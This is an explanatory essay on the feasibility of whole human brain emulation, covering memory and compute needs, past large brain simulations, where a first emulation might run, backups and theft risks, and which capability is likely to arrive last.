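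Zanichelli and colleagues consider the detailed model within reach of Colossus, a cluster that xAI built from 100,000 H100s, which they say has a theoretical speed of 10^20 FLOPS. Without the chips' specialised circuits, it would reach 6.7 × 10^18, or about twice that with less precise numbers. Colossus would therefore fall slightly short of what the model needs even if every chip ran at full speed, which rarely happens.

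### Why memory is the bottleneck

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought it would be easier to fit a brain model into memory than to run it at full speed. But they noticed that memory capacity was growing much faster than the speed at which computers could read it. They expected this to push designers towards many small processors, each with its own memory.

The imbalance has since become severe enough to be called the "memory wall". According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the peak speed of processors has tripled about every two years, while the rate at which chips can read their memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to a 59,000-fold gain in processor speed, a 110-fold gain in the rate of reading memory and a 29-fold gain in link capacity.

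The detailed model stores about 16 bytes for each synapse, including its strength, its short-term state and which neuron it connects to. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 2.7 petabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would fill 34,000 of them.

Reading all this is a bigger problem than storing it:

170 trillion synapses × 16 bytes × 10,000 steps a second ≈ 27 exabytes a second

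An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading the synapses would take about 8 million chips. Estimates of 400,000 to 1 million chips for this kind of program assume that software can avoid about nine-tenths of the reads. It might do this by computing several time steps each time it loads a synapse, since a spike usually takes around a millisecond to affect the next neuron. If software couldn't avoid those reads, Colossus would run the detailed model about 80 times slower than a living brain.

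### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of those reads are unnecessary. Human cortical neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, so at nearly every one of the 10,000 steps, no spike has reached a given synapse. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Because the synapse's state decays along a known curve between spikes, the program can calculate the current state directly from the time elapsed, which takes roughly 100 operations.

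If each synapse receives one spike a second, the synapses need 1.7 × 10^16 FLOPS, about 800 times less than before. The neurons still need updating at every step, because the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no such shortcut. The total is therefore about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOPS, or 44 times less than the original estimate. By Zanichelli and colleagues' own numbers, the total for a human brain can't fall by more than a factor of about 47, because the neurons alone need 3 × 10^17 FLOPS. They nonetheless write that it falls by "several orders of magnitude" even in their detailed model. Sorting spikes and sending them between chips would reduce the saving further.

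Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that event-driven programs would be about as fast as ordinary ones, but they were comparing ways to update neurons. A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets 10,000 spikes a second, or one for every time step, so updating the neuron only when a spike arrives saves nothing. The saving comes from updating each synapse only when it receives a spike, which happens just once a second. Their formula for ordinary programs already assumed that synapses were updated this way.

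An event-driven program also moves much less data. If it reads and writes 64 bytes for each spike that reaches a synapse, the total is about 11 petabytes a second. But the spikes arrive at synapses scattered across memory, and chips may reach only 10–30% of their rated speed on scattered data. The emulation would then need 11,000 to 33,000 H100s at one spike a second, and three times as many at three spikes a second. Moving data would still limit the machine about as much as storing it. Programmers would also have to write much of the software themselves, since few of the tools that run brain models on AI chips support event-driven updates.

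### How many chips one emulation needs

Some estimates put a human emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, with 20,000 as the middle figure. They also assume that the emulation can learn and that its state takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. The middle figure is inconsistent with that state size, because 20,000 H100s have only 1.6 petabytes of memory in total.

An emulation that learns has to store more about each synapse, such as traces of recent activity, the calcium level and any lasting change in progress. This might add another 16 bytes per synapse. Engineers could save space by storing some of the numbers less precisely.

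| What the computer stores | Bytes per synapse | Total memory (petabytes) | H100s needed to hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed synapses, lower precision | 10 | 1.7 | 21,000 |
| Fixed synapses, full precision | 16 | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| Lasting plasticity, mixed precision | 26 | 4.4 | 55,000 |
| Lasting plasticity, full precision | 32 | 5.4 | 68,000 |

An emulation that learns would fit into 20,000 H100s only if its makers deleted about two-thirds of its synapses. They might delete the weakest, which have little effect individually but could matter in large numbers.

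A fair estimate is therefore about 20,000 to 35,000 H100s for an emulation with fixed synapses, and 55,000 to 70,000 for one that learns. Schons also estimates about 20,000 processors for an emulation that uses the simplest kind of neuron, and expects the processors to spend most of their time moving data.

Counting in H100s can mislead because newer chips have more memory as well as more speed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 19,000 of them could hold even the largest version in the table. El Capitan could hold the mixed-precision version and has about five times the speed that the event-driven model needs. A computer with enough memory and speed for a modest human emulation has therefore existed since 2024, but it is much less certain that the links between its chips could keep up.

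These figures cover only running the finished model. Its makers would first have to adjust its parameters to match experiments, which could mean running parts of it thousands of times. Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate how much computation this would take.

### The largest simulations so far

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. He avoided the memory problem by generating each connection from a formula when it was needed instead of storing it. An emulation can't do this, because no formula produces the connections of a particular person's brain.

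The table lists three later runs. The real-time factor is the number of seconds of brain activity that the computer simulates in one second, so a factor of 1 is human speed.

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Machine | Real-time factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 0.002 |
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 0.008 to 0.015 |
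| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Many compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 0.03 |

The Fudan team simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would take ten hours at the slowest speed. They extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses on average, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled real brain scans. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the whole cortex. But as with a digital twin, matching activity is weak evidence that the wiring is right.

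The mouse run had far fewer neurons but much more detail in each. The University of Electro-Communications (2025), which led the project with the Allen Institute, describes it as a virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex with 86 connected regions. According to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds, and the model had no plasticity, neuromodulators or detailed sensory input. This was a big advance on the largest comparable run in the roadmap, in which an IBM supercomputer in 2006 took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of 22 million six-compartment neurons with 11 billion synapses.

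The mouse run also shows that a brain model may use only a small fraction of a computer's peak speed. *CerebroSim* (2026) estimates its performance at 7.3 × 10^15 FLOPS. Fugaku can exceed 4 × 10^17, according to GeekWire (2025), so the model used less than 2% of the machine's peak. If the estimated speed applies to the 32-second result, each neuron needed about 26 billion operations per simulated second. At that rate, running 86 billion neurons in real time would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOPS. That is near the lower of the two recalculated figures for level 5 and about 160 times the demand of the five-compartment model.

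Brain models are still growing. RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs Fugaku, showed a simulation of about 86 billion human neurons at Expo 2025 in Osaka. *CerebroSim* (September 2026) describes a simulator for the LineShine supercomputer that works at a scale of 100 trillion synapses, more than half the number in a human brain.

None of the three runs in the table is an emulation, because none had a connectome. The models' connections were filled in from averages. The mouse model drew on databases of cell types and links between regions, so it has the right kinds of neurons in roughly the right places but not the synapses of any real mouse. The mouse and cerebellum models also cover only part of a brain. The runs are good evidence that computers can handle a simulation of nearly the right size, but they provide no evidence about whether an emulation built from a brain scan would work.

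### How fast the first emulation would run

Sandberg and Bostrom say in one chapter that early emulations are likely to run more slowly than the brain if computing power is scarce, but in another they expect even early ones to be "close to real-time".

The second answer relies on how researchers usually work. Most large models in 2008 ran hundreds or thousands of times slower than biology. Sandberg and Bostrom attribute this to researchers' habit of picking a model that would finish in a reasonable time on the computer they had, when they could have run a smaller one faster. The makers of a human emulation can't choose a smaller brain, so they can only leave out detail, wait for a better machine or accept a slow run. A team that has just spent billions of dollars on a scan will probably start with a slow run.

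At the other extreme, by some estimates, an emulation could run at up to five times human speed on 20,000 H100s. Each chip would simulate 4.3 million five-compartment neurons and take about 11 microseconds to calculate a step that represents 100 microseconds of brain time. That seems to leave plenty of time to spare.

But this counts only the arithmetic. A Hodgkin–Huxley compartment has at least four changing quantities, so each neuron has at least 20, and the chip has to read and rewrite them all at every step. Even at two bytes per number, that is 344 megabytes, which takes an H100 about 100 microseconds. The emulation would run at no more than human speed, and handling the synapses would slow it further. To go faster, the program would have to compute several steps each time it loaded a neuron.

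The first human emulation will therefore probably run slower than a person, perhaps 10 to 100 times slower in its first weeks. Engineers could then bring a modest model close to human speed. Emulation is probably decades away, so better hardware should help. If chips keep improving at the same rate, in twenty years 100,000 of them could run the detailed model at about human speed, even without event-driven updates. The makers might well use that gain to add biological detail instead. A model as detailed as the mouse cortex simulation would need more computing power than the gain provides.

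Running slowly would not harm the emulation, because its simulated body and surroundings could slow down to match. Simulating them would also add little to the computing power needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that surroundings convincing to all the senses would need several hundred trillion operations per second, which is less than the capacity of ten H100s. But the emulation couldn't hold a normal conversation with anyone outside the simulation. At a hundredth of human speed, a ten-second answer would take about 17 minutes.

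Low speed would also make it hard to test whether the emulation learns correctly. At the same speed, a month of its life would take more than eight years, so its makers might need years to notice the drift that a slightly wrong learning rule can cause.

### Special-purpose chips and energy

Engineers have built chips for networks of spiking neurons, called neuromorphic chips. They keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a spike arrives, which addresses both main problems with ordinary chips. IBM's TrueNorth, from 2014, had a million neurons and 256 million synapses on each chip. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

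About 75 Hala Points would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take about 1,330, so memory is the limit here too. Hala Point's neurons average about 110 synapses each, compared with about 2,000 in the human brain.

Neuromorphic chips are attractive mainly because they use less power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 34,000 that could hold a full-precision fixed-synapse emulation would draw about 24 megawatts, and the 68,000 for an emulation that learns would draw about 48 megawatts, not including cooling. Intel gives Hala Point's maximum power as 2,600 watts, so 1,330 of them would draw about 3.5 megawatts, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. The comparison with H100s somewhat favors Hala Point, because its neurons are usually simpler than the five-compartment ones in the H100 estimates.

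Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study's prediction that heat would become the main limit on very large computers, except in machines that consist mostly of memory, which can stay cool because little of it is active at once. They doubted that emulations would benefit from this exception because they expected the computer to update most of the model at every step. Event-driven synapses would leave nearly all the memory idle at any moment, which removes much of that objection.

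The first emulation will probably run on general-purpose chips rather than neuromorphic ones. Its makers won't know in advance which biological details they need, and they will want to change the model every time it fails. Changing the model is easy in software but slow or impossible on a chip with one kind of neuron built in. The detailed neuron models they are likely to start with are also the hardest to make event-driven. Neuromorphic chips make more sense once somebody has a working emulation and wants to run it cheaply or make many copies.

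### How much computing the brain itself does

The brain may do far less useful computing than these figures suggest. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOPS would more likely than not be enough to do what the brain can do, given the right software. Fifteen H100s could supply that much computing power, which is about 320 times less than the event-driven model needs and 14,000 times less than the step-by-step one.

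Older estimates of this kind vary widely. Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do the same image processing, then scaled up to the whole brain and got about 10^14 operations per second. Ralph Merkle worked from the energy used by signals in the brain and got about 2 × 10^15. Both methods estimate how much computation the brain does or has the energy to do, so they leave out the extra computation needed to simulate how it works. For example, a computer needs thousands of operations to calculate the flow of ions through a membrane, which happens in the brain without any calculation.

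Carlsmith's estimate is therefore for an efficient program with human abilities, and nobody knows how to turn a scan into such a program. The estimate hints at how much computing power engineers might eventually save by simplifying a working emulation. The higher figures are a better guide to what the first emulation would need.

Even a very efficient emulation of a particular person would need much more memory than fifteen H100s have, because it has to store what that person has learned. Estimates of storage per synapse are about one bit from theoretical models of how networks store memories, and three to five bits from studies of how neurons can connect. At one bit each, 170 trillion synapses would need about 21 terabytes, the memory of about 270 H100s. At five bits each, they would need about 1,300 H100s.

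## Where the first emulations would run, and whether they would share machines

The computer that runs a human emulation will use nearly all its processing power and memory on the brain. It also has to provide a body and an environment for that body. Whoever operates the computer will be able to pause, copy or delete the emulated person.

### The complete system

The body model in Sandberg and Bostrom's design would send the brain model sensations and some information about the body's condition, such as its glucose level. If the makers used a robot instead of a simulated body, the body program would only translate between nerve signals and the robot's motors and sensors. Sandberg and Bostrom also allow for a living body with electronic connections to its nerves.

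Outsiders would also find it easiest to make contact through the virtual surroundings. A doctor could speak through a virtual telephone, for example, so nobody would have to work out how to feed speech directly into the brain model.

Sandberg and Bostrom call the supervising software the "exoself", a term from the novelist Greg Egan. It would allocate computing power, make backups, collect diagnostic data, and keep intruders out with firewalls and encryption. The emulated person might be able to use some of its services through controls in the virtual world.

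An "adequate" body or environment provides enough of the right signals for the emulation to function and for testers to evaluate it. A "convincing" one is hard or impossible to tell from the real thing. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the game engines of 2008 were probably already adequate for testing, although those engines covered only sight and sound.

Sight would take most of the several hundred teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) needed for convincing surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 518 to 1,037 teraFLOPS for realistic images at 30 frames a second, but think it may be too high because the eye sees fine detail only at the centre of its view. For the body, they start from a simulation of 30 arm muscles that took one processor 240 seconds per frame. They scale this up to about 600 muscles and get roughly 100 teraFLOPS, but don't give a frame rate. At 30 frames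 a second, and assuming the processor does three billion operations a second, the figure would be closer to 430 teraFLOPS. At the highest figures, body and surroundings together would need about 22 H100s, compared with at least 20,000 for the brain.

Some senses are hard to simulate for other reasons. Simulated touch may need updating every thousandth of a second to be convincing, and nobody had simulated smell or taste for virtual reality when Sandberg and Bostrom wrote. But the simulated surroundings only have to be plausible. People can miss a 20% change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and a 3% change even when they are.

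People can go a few days without sensation or movement before their thinking suffers, and for an emulation those would be days of its own time. If it ran at a hundredth of human speed, three such days would take 300 days in the laboratory, so engineers could test an early emulation in crude surroundings for months. Convincing surroundings would matter more once somebody wanted the emulation to go on living.

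It is less clear how closely the body must resemble the original, and Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments on both sides. Skilled movements depend on the length and weight of a person's limbs, and hormones constantly affect mood and drives, so a generic body might spoil some skills and alter temperament. But people who lose limbs or get cochlear implants keep their memories and their identity. An emulation that can learn could probably adapt to a generic body, but one with fixed synapses could not, so a violinist emulated that way would need virtual arms very like her own.

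Connecting the body will probably be harder than computing it. Even Eon's virtual fly needed separately trained programs to walk.

### What "sharing" can mean

Emulations on separate machines could share a virtual world. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a future economy run by emulations. He writes that they can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals between them take less time than their reactions. He puts the limit at 15 kilometres for emulations a thousand times faster than people. By the same reasoning, the limit at human speed is about 15,000 kilometres, so emulations on different continents could usually talk in the same virtual room.

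Several emulations could also run on one machine, each with its own chips and memory. They would not have to meet or know about each other. How many fit depends mainly on memory. LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer that runs *CerebroSim*, has about 13 petabytes of memory, enough for two emulations that learn.

A single emulation could also share a machine with unrelated work, either by running on different chips at the same time or by taking turns. *CerebroSim*'s largest run used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), which left about a fifth free. The same model could have run on 4,608 nodes at just over a quarter of the speed. The first human emulation will probably share a computer with other work, because most machines large enough to run it will exist for other purposes.

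### Who might host the first one

Few authors have written about where the first emulations would run. Sandberg and Bostrom concentrate on the software and hardware, while Hanson mostly describes a later world in which emulations are cheap. Any comparison of possible hosts for the first emulation must therefore be largely inferred from how researchers use big computers now.

The most concrete picture comes from Ulrich's essay for Carboncopies, *What Will the First Substrate Independent Mind Look Like?* He imagines a machine the size of several rooms, in a sealed metal case, with a huge power supply. Scientists and engineers watch it around the clock in a clean room, and a security team guards the building. When a scientist speaks to the emulation, it answers in text on a screen. Ulrich expects the machine to be crude, expensive and fragile, and thinks the first emulation might last only a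 few seconds.

Two readers replied that the emulation should have senses from the start, and one of them thought adding a simulated body would be trivial. The body would add little to the computing power required, but connecting it to the brain would not be trivial.

Ulrich's estimate of several rooms assumes computers like today's. With such computers, it may be too small, because the chips for a full-precision fixed-synapse emulation would draw about 24 megawatts before cooling. His claim that the emulation would need constant supervision is more convincing. If each of 34,000 chips failed once every five years on average, one would fail about every 77 minutes.

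With a dedicated machine, the makers could stop the emulation at any time, examine any part of it and run it for years. But they would have to pay for the machine before they knew whether the emulation worked.

Brain modellers today often run their simulations on computers they don't own. *Continuous benchmarking* (2026), a paper on testing brain-simulation software, used time granted by an allocation committee on a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany. The mouse cortex model and *CerebroSim* also ran on national supercomputers. A human emulation could start the same way, without its makers having to build a computer for it.

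A time slot is long enough for a first test, but at a hundredth of human speed the emulation would experience only about 14 minutes in 24 hours. Testing whether it could form lasting memories would take many slots, and between them it would exist only as a stored file. Modellers already have a milder version of this problem. According to *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), brain-scale simulations run about ten times slower than real time, which makes it hard to study learning that takes hours or days.

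Renting chips from a cloud company would avoid the purchase and the wait for a slot. But scattered spare capacity would be no use, because the parts of a brain model exchange messages constantly. *CerebroSim*'s largest run had about 295,000 processes, each sending spikes to some 19,000 others on average. The typical message was 357 bytes, while network links work efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes, so the program has to bundle messages. The renters would need a fixed block of tens of thousands of closely linked chips, perhaps for months, which would be much like having a dedicated machine that somebody else owned.

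The first human emulation will most likely start in time slots on a large computer built for other work. If it behaves well enough to be worth keeping, its makers will look for a long lease or a machine of their own.

The finished model could run far from the laboratory that made it, but the raw images would be hard to move. Transferring 1.1 zettabytes at 10 terabytes a second would take three and a half years. Unless engineers compress the images heavily, the computers that trace the wiring will have to be close to the microscopes.

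### How far apart its parts could be

If no single site had enough chips, the operators might try to spread one emulation over several. The brain's own signal delays would then limit the distance between sites. Fast axons carry spikes at about 100 metres a second, so Sandberg and Bostrom put the shortest delay across the brain at about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, and they conclude that placing processors further apart would add delays that the brain doesn't have. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, which reduces the limit to 200 kilometres.

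The limit shrinks as the emulation speeds up, because a millisecond of brain time then takes less than a millisecond on the clock.

| Speed of the emulation | Clock time for 1 ms of brain time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in optical fibre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hundredth of human speed | 100 ms | 30,000 km | 20,000 km |
| A tenth of human speed | 10 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Human speed | 1 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
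| Five times human speed | 0.2 ms | 60 km | 40 km |

These distances are physical upper limits. They leave no time for calculation or for switches along the route, and they assume that each site holds a separate part of the brain, so that only the brain's long connections run between sites. Neurons close together can have much shorter delays. In *CerebroSim*'s model, signals between processes take 76 time steps on average, but the fastest take only one. With typical steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a one-step connection could span at most 20 kilometres of fibre if the emulation ran at human speed.

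A single connection with a short delay between sites could slow down the rest of the emulation. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* explains that all nodes exchange their spikes at the same time, at intervals set by the shortest delay in the model. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, point out that processors are often idle during these exchanges while they wait for messages.

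Their solution lets each processor run ahead for a set number of steps while keeping a record of its neurons' recent states. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates from there. If the neuron should not have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the false spike. A model of the marmoset brain ran up to 1.4 times as fast with this method as with the original program. The method might help to link two sites, but if most of the spikes between them arrived late, the processors would spend much of their time recalculating.

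The amount of data would be less of a problem. If all 86 billion neurons fired once a second and each spike took eight bytes, sending every spike to a second site would require about 690 gigabytes a second. Four LineShine nodes have enough network capacity for that. Many neurons connect only to others nearby, so the real figure would be lower.

Two data centres in the same region could therefore run one emulation together at human speed, and a very slow emulation could in principle span continents. But *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) identifies communication between nodes as the main bottleneck in large distributed simulations of point neurons, even inside a single cluster. On LineShine, one hop between nodes takes about a microsecond, a thousandth of the shortest delay across the brain. Operators would give up such fast communication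 only if they couldn't find enough chips in one place.

### Pausing, saving and resuming

An emulation that takes turns with other work has to be loaded into the machine's memory before each turn and saved afterward. At 10 terabytes a second, loading a state of 4 petabytes takes 400 seconds, or nearly seven minutes, and saving it takes just as long. Loading and saving together take up less than 1% of a 24-hour slot but 22% of a one-hour slot. An ordinary computer switches between programs many times a second, but a computer that swapped emulations every few minutes would spend most of its time moving data. The operators could instead leave a paused emulation in memory, but this would tie up tens of thousands of chips.

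The emulated person would not notice the pause itself. The program would calculate her next moment from the same voltages, so she would continue the same thought whether the pause lasted a second or a year. A saved state would also keep the pattern of firing, which the original scan loses. But every chip would have to save the same instant, including spikes still travelling between neurons.

After a pause, she might notice a change in her surroundings. If she were talking to a visitor by video, the visitor would seem to jump or vanish mid-sentence. The operators could pause a virtual world along with her, but if she had a robot body, it might fall over.

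Frequent backups would be difficult at first. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. At human speed, a full 4-petabyte copy would take longer than five minutes to write, and a day's worth would fill more than an exabyte. The supervising software would have to save only what had changed, or make backups less often. With hourly backups, an emulation would lose half an hour of memories on average in each crash. If a chip failed every 77 minutes, such losses would happen many times a day unless the software could replace a failed chip without restoring the last backup.

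### Why running slowly would save little

An emulation that runs at half speed does half as much calculation per second but needs just as much memory. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains what Hanson concludes from this. If p is the cost of processing at human speed, m is the cost of memory and s is the emulation's speed as a fraction of human speed, the cost of running it is roughly:

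cost = p × s + m

When processing makes up most of the cost of running an emulation, halving its speed nearly halves the cost. Below a speed of about m/p, memory makes up most of the cost, and slowing down further saves very little. Hanson estimated that this speed is between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that speed, the history of the universe would feel like about a year.

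The first emulations will probably run at close to human speed. The 34,000 H100s needed to hold a fixed-synapse emulation in memory can do about seven times as much arithmetic as the event-driven model requires in real time. Running the emulation at a tenth of human speed would save some electricity, but its memory would still require every chip.

Running the emulation very slowly would save more if the operators kept the synapses on cheaper solid-state drives and fetched each one when a spike arrived. If every synapse receives one spike a second, the program has to read about 4 petabytes for each second of brain time. With drives that can be read at 10 terabytes a second, the emulation would run at least 400 times slower than a person. This could suit a project that had a finished model but could not get a large machine, although a minute's conversation would take most of a working day.

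Hanson's best-known description of where emulations would run applies to a later stage, when they are cheap and do most jobs. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* quotes him describing "a few huge tall hot cities" full of computer hardware, with about half their volume taken up by cooling pipes. The cities are dense partly because he expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times faster than a person, so colleagues have to be physically close to meet. The makers of a single slow emulation wouldn't need to put it near others, so they would look for a site with electricity, cooling and people who could repair the machine.

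### What a host could do to an emulation

The host would have more power over an emulation than any hospital or prison has over a person. It could copy her without her knowledge, or delete her. Sandberg and Bostrom mention that outsiders could introduce signals directly into the brain model, including simulated drugs. An operator might use this to calm a frightened emulation or make a reluctant one more compliant. If she refused a request, the operator could restore the previous day's backup and ask again differently, and she would not remember refusing.

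Such tampering would be hard to detect. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file, can show whether anyone has altered a stored copy. It can't do this for a running emulation that learns, because its synapses change all the time. An independent auditor could keep an old backup and a log of every input, then rerun the emulation from the backup with the same inputs and check that it reached the same state. This would work only if the program gave identical results every time, and it would take as much computing as the original run. It would also mean putting another copy of the person through the same experiences.

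Hanson thinks most emulations would fear theft. He told io9 that a thief could torture a stolen copy to extract secrets or force it to compete with the original, and that just a credible threat to do so could give the thief power.

The size of the first emulations would give them some protection against theft. Copying 4 petabytes over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take 3.7 days, and the thief would then need a very large computer to run the copy at anything like human speed. But the thief could store the file until computers improved, on disks that would cost about $44,000 at 2023 prices. Backups made to protect an emulation from accidents would also make it easier to steal, because each would give thieves another target.

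Encryption helps protect stored copies of an emulation, but a running one is harder to protect because the chips compute on decrypted data. On rented hardware, the machine's owner might be able to read that data unless the chips had built-in protection.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk to society depends heavily on computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights over computing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if computing time is easy to steal. They also think publishing the technology would make it safer if the host computers can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if they can't. They lean towards the more hopeful view and tentatively recommend open research and open-source software.

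Stolen computing time is not much of a threat while an emulation needs tens of thousands of chips, because the chips' owner would soon notice that they were busy. It would become a threat if later emulations fitted on a small cluster. A project could publish its software but keep the scan private, so that outsiders could look for security flaws without getting a copy of anybody's brain.

It is unclear who would own the first human emulation. The host would own the chips, the scanning project might claim the file, and the original person might have left instructions about both. If the emulation ran on a national supercomputer, a government agency would have physical control. If it ran on a cloud service, the company could end the contract. The people controlling a dedicated machine would probably have careers that depended on the result.

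An independent trustee with a sealed backup could protect the emulation from deletion, but not from copying. The project could also encrypt the stored copies and divide the key among several organisations, so that none of them could start a new copy alone. Whoever operated the machine would still control the copy already running.

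## Which capability arrives last, and how that shapes the first emulation

A project to emulate a human brain needs scanners, enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model, and computers to run it. Sandberg and Bostrom think these are unlikely to become ready at the same time, and that it matters a lot which comes last. The order affects how much warning people would get before the first human emulation and how many copies its host could run.

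### Three possible orders

If computing power arrives last, researchers would already know how to scan and model a brain, but their machines could run only small ones. They could emulate an insect first, then a mouse once computers had improved, then a larger mammal. This progression would let people roughly estimate when a human emulation would arrive. The first one would take up one of the largest computers in the world, would probably run slowly, and might remain the only copy for years.

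If microscopes are good enough but too slow, the date of the first emulation depends on money. A government or rich company could buy thousands of microscopes and finish early, or nobody might want to pay. Sandberg and Bostrom think this would put emulation under more political and economic control. The same is true if computing power is the last capability to arrive, because money can buy computers too.

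If neuroscience comes last, fast scanners and large computers will already exist, but the models won't work. Money helps less in this case. Once somebody finds what was missing, researchers could move quickly from emulating simple animals to emulating people, on fairly small computers, before society had thought much about it. The owners could also copy the emulation immediately. Sandberg and Bostrom expect the same kind of surprise if the missing piece is scanning resolution, because a microscope that can resolve the necessary detail would work on any brain.

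In practice, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out, the fields support each other, so slow progress in one reduces demand and funding for the rest. Nobody is likely to buy 16,000 microscopes while the scans have no use. Large-scale scanning may therefore wait for neuroscience, even though it could in principle come first.

### Which one is holding things back in 2026

Computing is the capability least likely to arrive last. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that commercial demand funds better computers, whereas few people work on automated ways of reading a neuron's properties from a scan, which have few other uses. A machine with enough memory for a modest human emulation already exists.

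Small animals give better evidence. Schons says that a single 1980s chip could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has, and that a gaming computer can run a fly's brain. Yet no one has completely emulated either animal. Computing could still become the obstacle for humans if an emulation needs as much detail as the 2025 mouse cortex simulation, because El Capitan would then be more than a thousand times too slow.

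Scanning is detailed enough to trace wiring but still too slow. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that processing and interpreting images was more of a bottleneck than acquiring them. AI has since solved much of the processing problem. Schons credits Google's PATHFINDER with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold. The remaining work, at least for the wiring, is mostly buying and running microscopes.

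Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, thinks the central problem is getting the data to set each neuron's parameters. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and fewer than a third of them when it can move.

The rate at which neural activity can be recorded has grown quickly but is still far too low to cover a whole mouse or human brain. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Microscopes can now record a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. (Schons calls this a 1,000-fold gain, but his figures give 20,000-fold.) Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. If the rate kept growing as it has for the past 40 years, it would reach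 the mouse figure in about 26 years and the human one in about 55. Even then, microscopes could not record most of a living human brain because light could not reach it.

The alternative is to infer what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treat neuroscience as the part that responds least to funding, but money can relieve a shortage of data by buying more recordings. Schons thinks that about $100 million would pay for an industrial pipeline that records and scans many insects or young fish. If data is what neuroscience lacks, progress will be more gradual and more visible than the surprise case suggests. If the data arrive and the models still fail, the missing part is understanding, and a sudden breakthrough becomes more plausible.

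Even a sudden breakthrough would not immediately produce a human emulation unless somebody had already scanned a human brain. A scan that uses thousands of microscopes for a year would be hard to hide. Somebody might scan a brain early for medical research, but they would have to choose which molecules to record before anyone knew which ones mattered.

As of 2026, the most likely order is therefore that researchers first get the neuroscience right in animals, and then a large and public project scans a person. Computers would have been ready for some time by then. The first human emulation would not be a great surprise, but it could be easy to copy.

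### From worm to human

In the roadmap's first phase, researchers work on small pieces of tissue. They find out what level of detail a model needs, show that they can deduce function from a scan, and build a largely automated pipeline that turns a tissue sample into a model. In the second phase, they apply the pipeline to larger and larger brains.

| Milestone | What it would test | Progress by 2026 |
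| --- | --- | --- |
| Worm, or another animal with a fixed set of neurons | Whether the pipeline can copy a whole nervous system | Complete wiring maps, and models that move but can't learn |
| Insect or snail | Whether the emulation behaves properly and learns | Complete fly maps, and a model that predicts some reflexes |
| Mouse or rat | Whether the method works on a mammal's brain | About a cubic millimetre mapped |
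| Larger mammal | How well memory, skills and individuality survive, and whether the method is safe | No whole-brain map |
| Human | Whether people can interact with the emulation | A simulation of the right size with estimated wiring |

The insect or snail could provide the first evidence that memories survive. Researchers might train a snail to avoid a certain smell, then scan it. If its emulation avoided the smell and the emulation of an untrained snail did not, the scan must have captured the memory.

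A project could skip some of these steps. Sandberg and Bostrom say the first emulated animal may be more complex than a worm, and suggest freshwater snails and fruit flies. Schons explains that the worm is hard to record from because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls, and its body coils into shapes that no current tracking software can follow. Recording methods often don't transfer between species, so solving the worm's problems might not help much with a fish.

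Schons expects the first success with a whole brain to be in the zebrafish. A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then imaged the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. Worm researchers have rarely had both kinds of data from the same animal.

Critics of emulation often point out that forty years of work on the worm's tiny nervous system have produced very little. Schons attributes this to the difficulty of recording living neurons, which is only partly reassuring because human neurons are even harder to record.

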